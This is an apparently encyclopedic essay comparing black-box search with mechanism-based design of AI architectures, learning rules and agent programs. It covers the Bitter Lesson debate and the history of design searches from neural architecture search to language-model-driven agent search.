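# Black-box search and mechanism-based design of AI systems

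## Two ways to arrive at an AI design

Before an AI system learns anything, someone must choose its design. The design may be an architecture (which layers a neural network has and how they connect), a learning rule (how training changes the network) or, for an agent built around an existing language model, the program that controls what the model receives and which tools it can call. Training then finds the weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network. Researchers can arrive at a design by trying many candidates and keeping the one that scores best. They can also start from a hypothesis about how the parts will work together and use it to derive a design that should succeed.

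White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, trace automated search for AI designs to the late 1980s, though it drew wide attention only after 2017. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts it with what he calls the "manual AI approach", in which researchers discover the pieces of intelligence one by one and trust that somebody will later fit them together. His distinction is about whether people or an algorithm do the work, rather than whether they rely on understanding or trial. A researcher who tries forty variants by hand and keeps the best is doing what a program could do. Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, complain that architectures improve through an opaque process of heuristics and individual experience, which is manual work with little theory of mechanism.

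### The terms

A design space is the set of all designs that a search can express and try. White and colleagues put the size of common ones at between a few thousand and more than 10<sup>20</sup> architectures. A proposal generator produces the next candidate, by random change or with a language model. An evaluator trains or runs the candidate and returns an aggregate score, which is one number, or a few, summarising behaviour over many test cases. An aggregate score such as "71% correct on a thousand questions" does not show which questions the system missed, or why. Some papers use other names for these parts. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), for instance, splits the search for agent programs into a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function.

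On the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the mechanism of a phenomenon is a set of parts that bring it about through what they do and how they are organised. Because of this organisation, the parts jointly do something that none of them does alone, unlike the parts of a heap, whose weights simply add up. A mechanism hypothesis about an AI system is a claim about which parts do what, and how they interact to produce the system's behaviour. "Attention layers look up earlier words, and later layers use what they found" is a small mechanism hypothesis. "Models with attention layers score higher" may be true, but it isn't a mechanism hypothesis because it doesn't describe what the layers do or how they interact.

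Black-box search means choosing among designs by aggregate score alone, with no hypothesis about why a design works. Mechanism-based design means choosing a design because a mechanism hypothesis predicts that it will work.

The first of these definitions is narrower than the usual one in optimisation research. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, define black-box optimisation as the search for

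$$x^* \in \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f(x)$$

where one can evaluate $f$ but has neither its formula nor its gradients. In that usage the black box is the objective. An optimiser may read the manual, the names of the variables and an expert's advice, and it is still doing black-box optimisation. What matters for the comparison with mechanism-based design is the grounds on which somebody picks a candidate, and an optimiser that has read the manual may have grounds beyond the scores.

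### Choosing the design and training the weights

White and colleagues write the architecture problem as one minimisation inside another:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

$a$ is a design from the design space $\mathcal{A}$, $w$ stands for the weights, and the two losses measure error on the training data and on separate validation data. The right-hand part is training, which finds good weights for a fixed design. The left-hand part compares the designs after training. Each call to the evaluator therefore includes a full training run, or a substitute that needs less computation, which is why searching over designs takes so much compute.

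Training is itself a search. Gradient descent repeatedly computes which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error and adjusts all the weights slightly. Nobody has a hypothesis about what any particular weight should be. In this sense, nearly all modern AI comes out of a search, and Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* counts gradient descent as search. But this doesn't settle how to arrive at $a$, which somebody still has to supply at the level above. Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes the two levels using a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The trained model plays the game, and a separate learning algorithm, which people wrote, edits the model. Byrnes says architecture search mostly adjusts a few legible settings inside a human-written algorithm.

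The two levels can both use gradients. Some methods represent the choice between layer types as a continuous variable during the search, follow the gradient of the validation loss, and round the variable to a definite choice at the end. White and colleagues class many such methods separately from black-box optimisation, which is reasonable because the methods use gradients. They still count as black-box search in the sense defined above, because a gradient of the aggregate score shows which way the score improves but doesn't explain why.

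### A design space of 1,024

Take a small sequence model, a network that reads a text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and predicts what comes next. It has five layers, and each layer is a slot that takes one of four options:

- full attention, which compares the current token with every earlier one and draws information from those that match, at a cost that grows with the square of the text's length;
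- window attention, which does the same over the most recent stretch of text only;
- a recurrence, which keeps a summary of fixed size and rewrites it at every token;
- a convolution, which takes a weighted sum of earlier inputs.

Four options in each of five slots give 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 designs. Real design spaces can be much larger. *DASH* (2026) describes a hybrid language model (one that mixes layer types) as a list that assigns each layer full attention, window attention or linear attention (a form of recurrence). A 32-layer model therefore has about 1.85 quadrillion possible designs, which is too many to train.

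With 1,024 designs, black-box search could train every one and keep the best. Random search would draw some designs at random and keep the best of those. The chance that 60 draws include at least one of the top 51 designs, the best twentieth of the space, is 1 − (1 − 51/1024)<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. This result concerns only rank, so if the whole space is poor, its best twentieth is too. Random sampling, which takes a single design with no selection, has an expected score equal to the average of the space. Another search procedure would start from a decent design and try its 15 neighbours, the designs that differ from it in one slot. Whichever search a team uses, its only explanation for why the winner has a recurrence in slot two is that this design scored highest.

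A mechanism-based designer begins with what the model has to do. For example, the task may resemble a shell game, in which the text describes a series of swaps and the model must follow them to report what lies under a particular cup. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves a theorem about a formal version of this task, called state-based recall. Transformers, which rely on attention, cannot solve it if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds. Recurrent networks with limited numerical precision cannot solve it either. A model that switches once between a suitable recurrence and attention can solve it, in either order. When the recurrence comes first, the recurrent layer composes the swaps to track where the pointer now leads, and the attention layer fetches the value stored there.

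So the designer wants at least one recurrence and at least one full-attention layer. That leaves 1,024 − 2 × 3<sup>5</sup> + 2<sup>5</sup> = 570 of the 1,024 designs, provided the other layers can pass information through intact. The theorem has removed fewer than half the candidates. The designer can then argue that full attention takes a lot of compute, that one such layer is enough, and that recurrences should fill the other slots. Five designs remain, differing only in where the attention sits, and the theorem doesn't help choose among them. Theory can sometimes go further. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) derives a three-layer hybrid for a recall task and specifies how its embedding size and attention window must grow with the vocabulary and the length of the text. Without such a result, the designer trains all five and keeps the best, which is black-box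 search over a very small space.

The hypothesis may also be wrong, or correct but unhelpful. The *Olmo Hybrid* theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Researchers also disagree about how much attention a model needs for lookup. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) conjectures that, as long as the material fits in the fixed-size summary, apparent failures of recall come from gaps in the training data, not from the architecture. If so, a designer who adds attention as soon as a recurrent model fails at recall is often fixing the wrong problem. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), by contrast, concludes that the recurrent state does not work as a memory one can look things up in. It tests this by having a hybrid read a text, saving the attention memory and the recurrent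 state separately, and then having the model answer a question with only one of them in place. This is good evidence about hybrids but weaker evidence about purely recurrent models, because a recurrent layer trained alongside attention is under little pressure to learn lookup.

### Where a hypothesis can enter a search

The designer who trained the last five candidates was combining black-box search with mechanism-based design, as designers normally do. A search has a design space, a proposal generator, an evaluator and a final choice, and a hypothesis about mechanism can inform any of them.

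The 570 designs show how a hypothesis about mechanism can enter through the choice of design space. According to White and colleagues, a small space full of hand-picked decisions is easier to search, while a large one built from primitive pieces takes longer to search but leaves room for new designs. Hand-picking does not always involve a hypothesis about mechanism, however. The design space of NAS-Bench-101, a well-known test bed for image classifiers, was inspired by two successful human-made networks, and a designer can copy what worked without knowing why it worked.

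A hypothesis that enters through the proposal generator affects the order in which a search tries things. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) presents a search system for image networks. The system keeps a bank of explicit conjectures about what kind of mechanism improves performance. Each conjecture starts with a confidence of 0.5. Supporting experiments move the confidence towards 1, contradicting experiments move it towards 0, and the system uses these records to guide what it tries next. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a search over agent programs, starts from 152 proposed directions. Each direction it pursues must specify a concrete source of wasted work and a change that would remove it.

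Two experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest how much such knowledge can help. They first ran a language-model optimiser on six practical problems, with the names and meanings of the variables hidden and then restored. Restoring them raised the mean score from 0.465 to 0.595, but adding further domain knowledge lowered it to 0.569. The gain from restoring names may not show the value of hypotheses, since names are not hypotheses and the model may have remembered good settings from its training data. The second experiment gives clearer evidence because it used artificial, anonymous problems, in which only four of twelve variables mattered. Telling the optimiser which four, and how the objective behaved around them, raised the score from 0.685 to 0.872. When told the wrong variables, it scored 0.682, about the same as with no hint.

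Poli and colleagues use a hypothesis only to choose how candidate designs are evaluated, so the search itself can be blind. They suppose that a language architecture does well mainly because it handles a set of small token-manipulation tasks efficiently: recalling a value when given its key, copying selected items while ignoring noise, and compressing a sequence into one token. They therefore score each candidate by training it on synthetic versions of those tasks, which takes minutes. At five minutes each, the 1,024 designs would take about 85 hours on one machine. To check this proxy, they trained more than 500 language models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that the rankings on the small tasks correlated with the rankings at scale, most strongly among architectures of the same class.

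The last point where a hypothesis can enter the process is the final choice. Suppose a team uses test scores to shortlist two designs, which score 71.2 and 71.0. It then picks the lower-scoring one because it hypothesizes that the design's attention layer should keep recall working on texts longer than any in the test.

A search is fully black-box only if no mechanism hypothesis enters at any of these points. Few real searches will meet this standard, so it is usually more informative to ask where hypotheses entered and how much they excluded.

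### Hard cases

A hyperparameter grid is a simple black-box search. A designer might train a model with every combination of four learning rates and three batch sizes, then keep the best of the twelve runs. The designer still has to choose which values to try. Choosing them because similar values worked last time involves no mechanism, but a designer who leaves out large learning rates because steps beyond a certain size overshoot a steep valley in the loss and climb its far side is using a small hypothesis about mechanism to narrow the search.

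An ablation study removes or moves one part of a system and measures what happens to the score. It can be an inquiry into mechanism if somebody has predicted the result from a claim about what the part does, but often it is a search. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) compares positions for the full-attention layers in a model that otherwise uses window attention, finds the middle best, and adopts it. This is a sensible way to choose a position, but it doesn't explain what the middle layers are doing. Ablating one part at a time can also miss interactions between parts. If the five slots each contributed separately to the score, 16 training runs would find the best of the 1,024 designs: one baseline, and the 15 designs that differ from it in a single slot. In the shell-game task, the slots don't contribute separately. Starting from five convolutions, adding only a recurrence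 or only attention would not solve the task, but adding both would, and the 16 runs could easily miss this.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, was designed at one level and found by search at another. People chose to combine a neural network with a tree search that plays out possible continuations. Their reason was based on how the two parts interact: looking ahead corrects the network's first estimate of a position, and the network then trains on the corrected estimates. This makes the design mechanism-based, while the weights were found by gradient descent. The tree search is a separate search over moves, which runs while the program plays and does not select the design or the weights.

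Scaling laws are the most awkward case, because they are theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes how the loss of large networks falls as a power law in computing power, data and number of parameters. The simplest form is $L = aC^{-b}$, where $C$ is the computing power spent on training and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to data, so the logarithm of the loss plots as a straight line against the logarithm of $C$. A team can train two designs at several small sizes, extend both lines, and build the design whose line is lower at the budget it plans to spend. That may be the design that did worse in the small tests, since lines with different slopes cross. The prediction may be very good, but $L$ is an aggregate score, and the formula has no terms for layers or what they do. A team that chooses this way is doing black-box search with a better evaluator.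 The paper compares such laws with those of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which scientists found as regularities first and understood later. Someone may yet derive the exponent $b$ from what the parts of a network do. A designer could then predict the slope before training anything, which a fitted line does not allow.

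## The argument for searching without a hypothesised mechanism

The case for black-box search has four premises:

1. People can measure whether an AI system succeeds before they can explain why it does.
2. Human hypotheses about what makes AI work have often been wrong, or unnecessary.
3. The parts of an AI system interact so strongly that nobody can predict their combined effect.
4. Search gets better as computing power grows, and human insight doesn't.

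The conclusion is that the best way to find a good design is to search through many and choose by score. This follows only with two further assumptions, that the design space contains good designs and that the search can find one with the resources available.

Most of the argument comes from two works of 2019. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit computing power end up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. Clune (2019) cites Sutton and applies the idea to the design of AI systems. He proposes AI-generating algorithms, or AI-GAs, which would produce general AI (roughly, AI as smart as humans or smarter) while leaving as little as possible for people to design. An AI-GA would need three "pillars", which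 are ways to learn architectures, to learn the learning algorithms themselves, and to generate environments for systems to learn in. Clune considered the third the hardest and least studied. He thought this path was more likely than manual design to reach general AI first, though with high uncertainty, and he wanted researchers to pursue both.

### 1. Measuring success before explaining it

Researchers can measure how well an AI design performs without knowing why it works, just as they can count the games a chess program wins without knowing why it plays well. They adopted batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, because it improved results, and only later disputed its inventors' explanation.

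Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, criticises attempts to build AI without understanding intelligence. He recounts a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about the ignorant person, so it can't make a network work better. He lists other proposals that avoid understanding intelligence, such as matching the brain's computing power, typing in huge numbers of common-sense facts, copying a brain from scans, or evolving an AI. He compares their supporters to alchemists, who couldn't say why a recipe should yield gold and so had no right to expect that it would. But he grants that copying a brain or evolving an AI would eventually work, even if evolution took a computer the size of the Moon.

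The forum LessWrong's later summary, in *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, drops this concession and says that any real progress requires true understanding. Machine learning is an easy counterexample, since it routinely produces programs that nobody understands and that beat the alternatives. Yudkowsky now gives much the same answer himself. In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares write that gradient descent has taken the field a long way without anyone having to understand intelligence, and that natural selection involved no understanding either. On another page, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they cite Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who studies the insides of neural networks and agreed in 2024 that people don't understand how these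 networks work.

Yudkowsky and Soares still hold that people could understand intelligence. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* they point out that scientists who declared something beyond explanation, as the vitalists did with life, have a very poor record, and that computer science already has exact answers to questions that once seemed unanswerable, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. People understand the principles behind the chess machine Deep Blue because they wrote its code. ChatGPT may have no short description, but in their view it doesn't follow that intelligence has to be messy.

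A commenter on the 2008 essay had doubted this, arguing that some systems are just a mass of details and that people master them by learning the details. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist and whether anyone will find them in reasonable time are separate questions. He seems right, and someone who has to choose a design this year needs an answer only to the second question.

So the premise is right that people can build capable systems without understanding intelligence. But the dispute is mostly about trained weights, and the people who choose a training method often do have an idea of why it should work. Yudkowsky allowed for this in the same comments, praising statistical learning because its practitioners can often say what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits.

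His objection about prediction is stronger. In the dialogue, he tells the admirer of neural networks that even if the admirer built an AI without understanding it, he couldn't predict that it would do anything good. A score covers only the cases somebody has tried, so we need a further reason to expect the same success elsewhere.

### 2. The record of human hypotheses

Sutton's essay is largely a list of approaches that relied on human knowledge and were outperformed. Most computer-chess researchers were building on human understanding of the game when a machine that relied on massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Twenty years later, the same happened in Go, where the successful programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants that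 built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, which are statistical and do much more computation. Computer vision researchers used to think of seeing as a search for edges or simple solid shapes, but deep networks have replaced their methods.

Sutton finds the same sequence in every field. Building in knowledge helps in the short term and pleases the researcher, but then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from somebody who scaled up search and learning instead. Clune divides the history of computer vision into stages. Researchers first tried to program the whole system, then designed detectors for edges and textures by hand and let machine learning combine them, and from about 2012 let networks learn the detectors as well. He expects that architectures and learning algorithms will also come to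 be learned rather than designed by hand.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week, in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He observed that image labelling, then among the most celebrated successes of deep learning, relied on convolution, which people had designed so that a network could recognise an object anywhere in the picture. He thought that making the network learn this would require many orders of magnitude more computation. Sutton himself concedes that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Yet convolution embodies a hypothesis about mechanism that turned out to be right. With enough training data, later image networks built on attention have managed without convolution, as Sutton might have expected, though people designed attention too.

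Brooks has shown that some hypotheses succeed, which the premise allows. It is more damaging that a high failure rate among hypotheses doesn't by itself favour search, because nearly every candidate in a search fails as well. Take the small sequence model with 1,024 possible designs, where 60 random draws have a 95% chance of including one from the best twentieth. Suppose a hypothesis picks out five designs and has a probability $p$ of being right, in which case one of the five is in the best twentieth. A team could train those five first and fall back on the 60 random draws if they disappoint. Its expected number of training runs is

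$$5 + 60(1-p)$$

which is below 60 whenever $p$ is greater than 1/12. The team could be wrong eleven times out of twelve and still break even, provided it can tell from the scores that its five designs have failed.

The historical record is also fairly weak evidence. Sutton chose his fields knowing how each had turned out, and he doesn't count the searches that came to nothing. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reviews whether large general models can replace specialised ones. It criticises both sides of the debate between scale and built-in structure on similar grounds, for relying mostly on assertion and isolated demonstrations. Its example from the side of built-in structure is Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio's claim that reliable generalisation beyond the training data needs built-in assumptions that scale alone won't supply. Goyal and Bengio list candidate assumptions but offer no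 broad test of whether current systems already have them.

None of Sutton's examples compares a design that a search found with one that people derived from a hypothesis. The losing approaches mostly built in knowledge of a domain, such as chess strategy or the vocal tract. People also designed Deep Blue, hidden Markov models and convolutional networks. Deep Blue searched over moves, and learning set the weights of the later systems. Sutton's recommendation fits this reading. He wants researchers to stop building in ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and to build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", though people would still have to write those methods.

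He has since clarified this in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, saying that AI does need "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation, and that prior knowledge and learning aren't opposed in principle. He goes further in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says that when a network generalises well, the researchers deserve the credit, because they tried representations until they found one that transferred. Gradient descent, he argues, only finds a solution to the problems it is trained on. Patel wasn't persuaded, and cited the widening range of mathematics and programming that language models can handle.

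Sutton's current project is itself a case of mechanism-based design. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), from MIT's student newspaper The Tech, describes his plan for an agent that keeps learning after release, with an architecture he calls OaK, for "options and knowledge". Each feature the agent forms creates a sub-problem, each sub-problem produces an option (a way of behaving that solves it), and each option adds to the agent's model of how the world responds to its actions. Sutton imagines the core as about five pages of code. He specifies what each part does and how it feeds the next, and he didn't arrive at this design by scoring thousands of alternatives. He has no large-scale results because the plan depends on reliable continual learning (learning new things without losing old ones), which he says the field doesn't have yet.

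Others who accept the lesson read it similarly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a claim about the builder's knowledge. On this reading, as computing power grows, people need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system still gains from concentrating on proteins. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild defends the idea that one gradual, error-driven kind of learning underlies a surprisingly wide range of AI systems, but he also holds in *The New Associationism* (2026) that their success depends on architectures far richer than anything the early theorists of such learning imagined.

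The lesson does count against mechanism hypotheses drawn from introspection. Sutton complains that researchers keep building systems to work the way they believe their own minds work, and his examples suggest that such beliefs are a bad guide. Clune, not Sutton, takes the further step from letting a system learn its content to letting a search choose its design, and he does so by extending a trend. By 2019 he could point to record-setting image networks found by architecture search, so he had some evidence that the trend would continue, but his claim was still a forecast.

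### 3. Parts that interact

Clune distrusts design by hand because he expects that combining the building blocks of an AI system would be extraordinarily difficult, even if researchers perfected every block. Machine-learning papers mostly introduce or refine one block at a time. He lists more than fifty, from convolution and attention to curiosity and theory of mind, and calls the list very partial. The blocks can be combined in many ways, and one version of a block may work well with some blocks and badly with others. When the assembled system fails, the faulty part is hard to identify because many of the parts are themselves networks that nobody understands. The most ambitious attempts he knew of had combined roughly six to thirteen blocks, and those teams couldn't assess what each block contributed, let alone test the alternatives. He adds that science rewards small teams for publishing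 a few papers a year, while combining all the blocks might need something like the Apollo programme.

This difficulty affects search too. If each of thirteen blocks is either in or out, there are 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 combinations. With a hundred blocks there are about 10<sup>30</sup>. Adding up the results of single-block studies leaves out the interactions between blocks, whereas a search scores whole designs, so its scores include them. But the search has to try the right combination before it can score it. When a part helps only when others are present, as in the shell-game task, most small changes to a mediocre design don't improve it, and the scores don't help the search choose what to try next.

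People can sometimes predict an interaction, as the *Olmo Hybrid* theorem shows, and engineers can choose parts that interact less. Clune's premise is plausible for a machine with dozens of learned modules and no theory of how they fit together, but it can be false for two or three kinds of layer. Even where the premise is true, it supports search only if the search can find good combinations among so many.

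### 4. Computing power and human insight

Sutton attributes the pattern he describes to the falling cost of computation. Researchers plan as though the computing power available to them were fixed. If it were, adding knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But far more computing power becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project, and methods that can use it outperform the others. Clune likewise favours AI-GAs partly because they could easily use any additional computing power.

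Brooks doubted that the supply would last. He cited computer architects who said that the doubling time for computing power on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty, and he asked that people count all the resources a solution uses, including energy and human ingenuity. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. The computing power behind the largest training runs has kept growing since 2019 despite the slowdown he described, but partly because companies spent much more, and he wanted that kind of spending counted. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) takes the middle position that scale is necessary but can't by itself explain recent progress or show where to go next.

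Searching over designs has a difficulty that searching over chess moves doesn't. If a team has $C$ units of compute and training one candidate takes $c$, it can try $C/c$ candidates. But teams with more compute usually also train larger models. If $C$ and $c$ both grow tenfold, the number of designs the team can try stays the same. It can try more by testing them at a smaller scale, but then it has to trust that the designs will rank the same at full size.

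Additional trials also bring diminishing returns. Suppose the scores in a design space follow a bell curve and a team draws designs at random. On average, the best of 100 designs will lie about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.24, and the best of 10,000 about 3.85. Each tenfold increase in trials brings a smaller improvement. A search that learns from earlier scores can do better, though how much better depends on whether good designs resemble one another.

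Human insight doesn't scale with computing power, but people can reuse it with almost no effort. Once somebody had thought of convolution, every team could use it. Insight may also come to be produced by AI systems. Patel suggested to Sutton that, once AI systems can do research, their number will grow with computing power, and it might then make sense to have millions of them working out hand-crafted solutions. Sutton questioned the scenario, arguing that whoever had such systems would already have solved the problem. He also said that the bitter lesson is an observation about seventy years of history and needn't hold for the next seventy. Language models that propose designs already turn computing power into conjectures, some of them about mechanism. If computing power can produce hypotheses as well as run trials, its growth is a reason to use more of it, but that doesn't require searching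 without hypotheses.

### Evolution as an existence proof

Clune's second motive for AI-GAs is that learning as much as possible is "the only approach that we are certain can work", since Darwinian evolution began with simple replicators and produced the human mind. This is better evidence about designs than anything in *The Bitter Lesson*, because a genome specifies how a brain grows and learns. Natural selection kept genomes according to how well their carriers reproduced, with no hypothesis about why.

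Evolution shows that such a search can succeed, but reveals little about how much computation it requires. Clune acknowledges that evolution used unfathomable amounts, and hopes that researchers can abstract what made it work into something computationally feasible. In his 2008 concession, Yudkowsky warned that one might have to simulate a quintillion planets, not just one. This warning deserves to be taken seriously because people could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced minds, so its success here doesn't reveal how often it fails.

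The same history may even favour trying to understand how intelligence works. Yudkowsky and Soares note that more or less the same genes gave people brains that could chip handaxes and, much later, design nuclear reactors. If every task had needed its own piece of brain, evolution couldn't have produced such general ability. So the genes must exploit some regularity, which people can hope to discover.

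Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, accepts that evolution produced general intelligence but argues that engineers will probably not produce it the same way. He pictures an AI that, like a brain, has a learning algorithm, which builds a model of the world and acts on it, and a separate part that calculates rewards. He considers it unlikely that an automated search will find both together, entangled in a black box whose structure nobody knows. He thinks people are more likely to write the learning algorithm, give it a reward function of their own, and let it learn the content. On this view, the program code corresponds to the genome, and engineers do the design work that evolution did.

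Byrnes argues partly from precedent. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds but didn't breed aeroplanes over many generations, and people directly invented every well-known learning algorithm. These examples show less about black-box search than they seem to, because what Byrnes calls the usual engineering approach includes trial and error, which can be black-box search done by hand.

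Byrnes's stronger argument is that automated design works best for algorithms that take little compute to run, so that the search can run them millions of times, and that are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier fits this description because it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture countless details about the shape and colour of trucks. A learning algorithm does not, because it may take weeks on a supercomputer to show what it can do, and he thinks it works by a few general principles, such as that things seen once are likely to appear again, or that things are often made of other things. He also expects a black-box learner to run many orders of magnitude slower than one that people wrote, because its workings would be too opaque for programmers or their software tools to make it efficient.

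The point about cost is sound for full-scale runs, though smaller tests weaken it. Byrnes's real disagreement with Clune is over whether learning algorithms are simple. Clune expects general AI to need dozens or hundreds of interacting blocks, while Sutton, with his five pages of code, is closer to Byrnes. One of Byrnes's own examples, DeepMind's AlphaStar, supports each side a little. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had what he calls a rather complicated learning algorithm with many components, but people wrote all of it, except perhaps the values of some settings.

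Byrnes also acknowledged that GPT-3, an early large language model, was an awkward case for his argument. In a sense, it learns things in its earlier layers and applies them in later ones, and gradient descent produced this ability without anyone programming it. He doubted that this type of learning would be enough for general AI, but language models have since become far better at using new information in their prompts, which makes the case a stronger objection now. He also knew of no search that had designed from scratch a learning algorithm with state-of-the-art results, though later searches for learning rules have challenged that claim.

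## How design searches work and what they have found

Most searches over AI designs run the same loop, whether the design is a network, a learning rule or an agent program. The biggest change since 2016 has been in how candidates are proposed. Earlier searches made random edits or learned which choices tended to score well. Now a language model often writes each candidate as code.

### The loop

A search needs designs written in a form that a program can change. The five-layer sequence model can be written as five letters, one per layer. For example, CRWAR stands for a convolution, a recurrence, window attention, full attention and another recurrence. Other searches encode a design as Python code or as the weights of a network.

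```
archive = starting designs, with their scores
while budget remains:
    parents   = pick from archive
    candidate = propose(parents)
    if candidate fails the cheap checks:
        continue                      # go back and propose another
    system = train or run candidate at small scale
    score  = evaluate(system)
    add candidate and score to archive

finalists = best designs in archive
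for each finalist:
    train at full scale
    score on tasks the loop never used
return the best finalist
```

In the five-letter example, the search might pick CRWAR from the archive and change its first letter to get ARWAR. The quick checks catch candidates that aren't worth training. The search may have already tried ARWAR, the code may crash, or a bug may let the model see later tokens, which makes its score meaningless because it can read the answer it should be predicting. If a candidate passes, the search briefly trains a small version of it on a proxy task, which stands in for the task people care about but takes less compute.

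The archive lets later candidates build on earlier ones. A search that keeps only its best design can get stuck if every small change to it lowers the score. Many searches therefore also keep weaker designs that differ from the best ones, or discard the oldest designs rather than the worst.

Full-scale runs check the results of the small ones, because designs may rank differently at full size and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Small runs make the search practical by saving compute. If a small run takes 1 unit of compute and a full run takes 1,000, then 1,000 small runs and five full ones take 6,000 units. Training all 1,000 candidates at full scale would take a million.

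### From random edits to language models

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google revived architecture search with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A small recurrent network proposed each image network by making one choice at a time, such as the height of a filter or the number of filters in a layer. The search trained each proposed network and used its accuracy on validation data as a reward, so choices that led to good networks became more likely. It trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The best had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. This was 0.09 percentage points lower than the error rate of the best earlier network of a similar kind.

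That search combined parts that people had already invented. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to start from almost nothing. Each candidate was a program with three functions, one to set up memory, one to predict and one to learn from an example. Each function was a list of basic mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The first programs were empty. At each step, the search picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them and made a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction. It then discarded the oldest program in the population.

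On tasks of telling two kinds of image apart, this process produced two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients. Further evolution added techniques that researchers already used, such as averaging the weights during training. AutoML-Zero thus showed that blind edits can rediscover parts of machine learning, but the tasks were tiny and most of the results were already known.

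Lion, an optimiser (a rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights), was more useful. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), also from Google, describes how an evolutionary search found it by editing programs, starting from the widely used optimiser AdamW. Lion's update is

$$u_t = \operatorname{sign}\big(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t\big)$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,(u_t + \lambda\theta_{t-1}), \qquad m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t$$

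Here $g_t$ is the current gradient, $m_t$ is a running average of past gradients, $\theta_t$ denotes the weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights shrink towards zero. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how fast old gradients fade. Because the rule keeps only the sign, every weight takes a step of the same size, apart from the shrinkage. Lion needs less memory than AdamW, which also stores an average of squared gradients.

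Lion raised the accuracy of one family of image models by up to 2% on the ImageNet benchmark, and on language modelling it did about as well as Adam (AdamW's close relative) or better. During the search, programs that did best on small proxy tasks often did poorly on large ones, so the researchers put the best ones through progressively larger tests. To get Lion, they then simplified the program that passed these tests, removing statements that contributed little.

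Random edits usually break code, but a language model's edits are much more likely to run because it has learned from a great deal of working code. Hu and colleagues used this in Meta Agent Search, their 2024 search for agent programs. A "meta agent" running on GPT-4 is given an archive of earlier agents and their scores. It describes a new idea, implements it as a Python function, and reviews its work twice for novelty. If the code fails during testing, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to fix it. The new agent then joins the archive whether or not it scored well.

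In one experiment, Hu and colleagues ran the search for 25 rounds on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. They used only small grids, with 20 puzzles for scoring candidates and 60 for the final test. The best agent beat five hand-designed ones. It refined its answers with several kinds of feedback, which built on additions the search had made in rounds 5, 11 and 12. Those additions hadn't produced high scores immediately, so a search that kept only the highest-scoring agent could have discarded them.

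Agents from other runs beat the hand-designed agents by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 points on a mathematics test. The agents found on that mathematics test also led by 25.9 and 13.2 points on two other mathematics tests. The agents in the ARC experiment ran on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, so the gain there shows how much a weak model could benefit from better code, but not that a current model would benefit as much.

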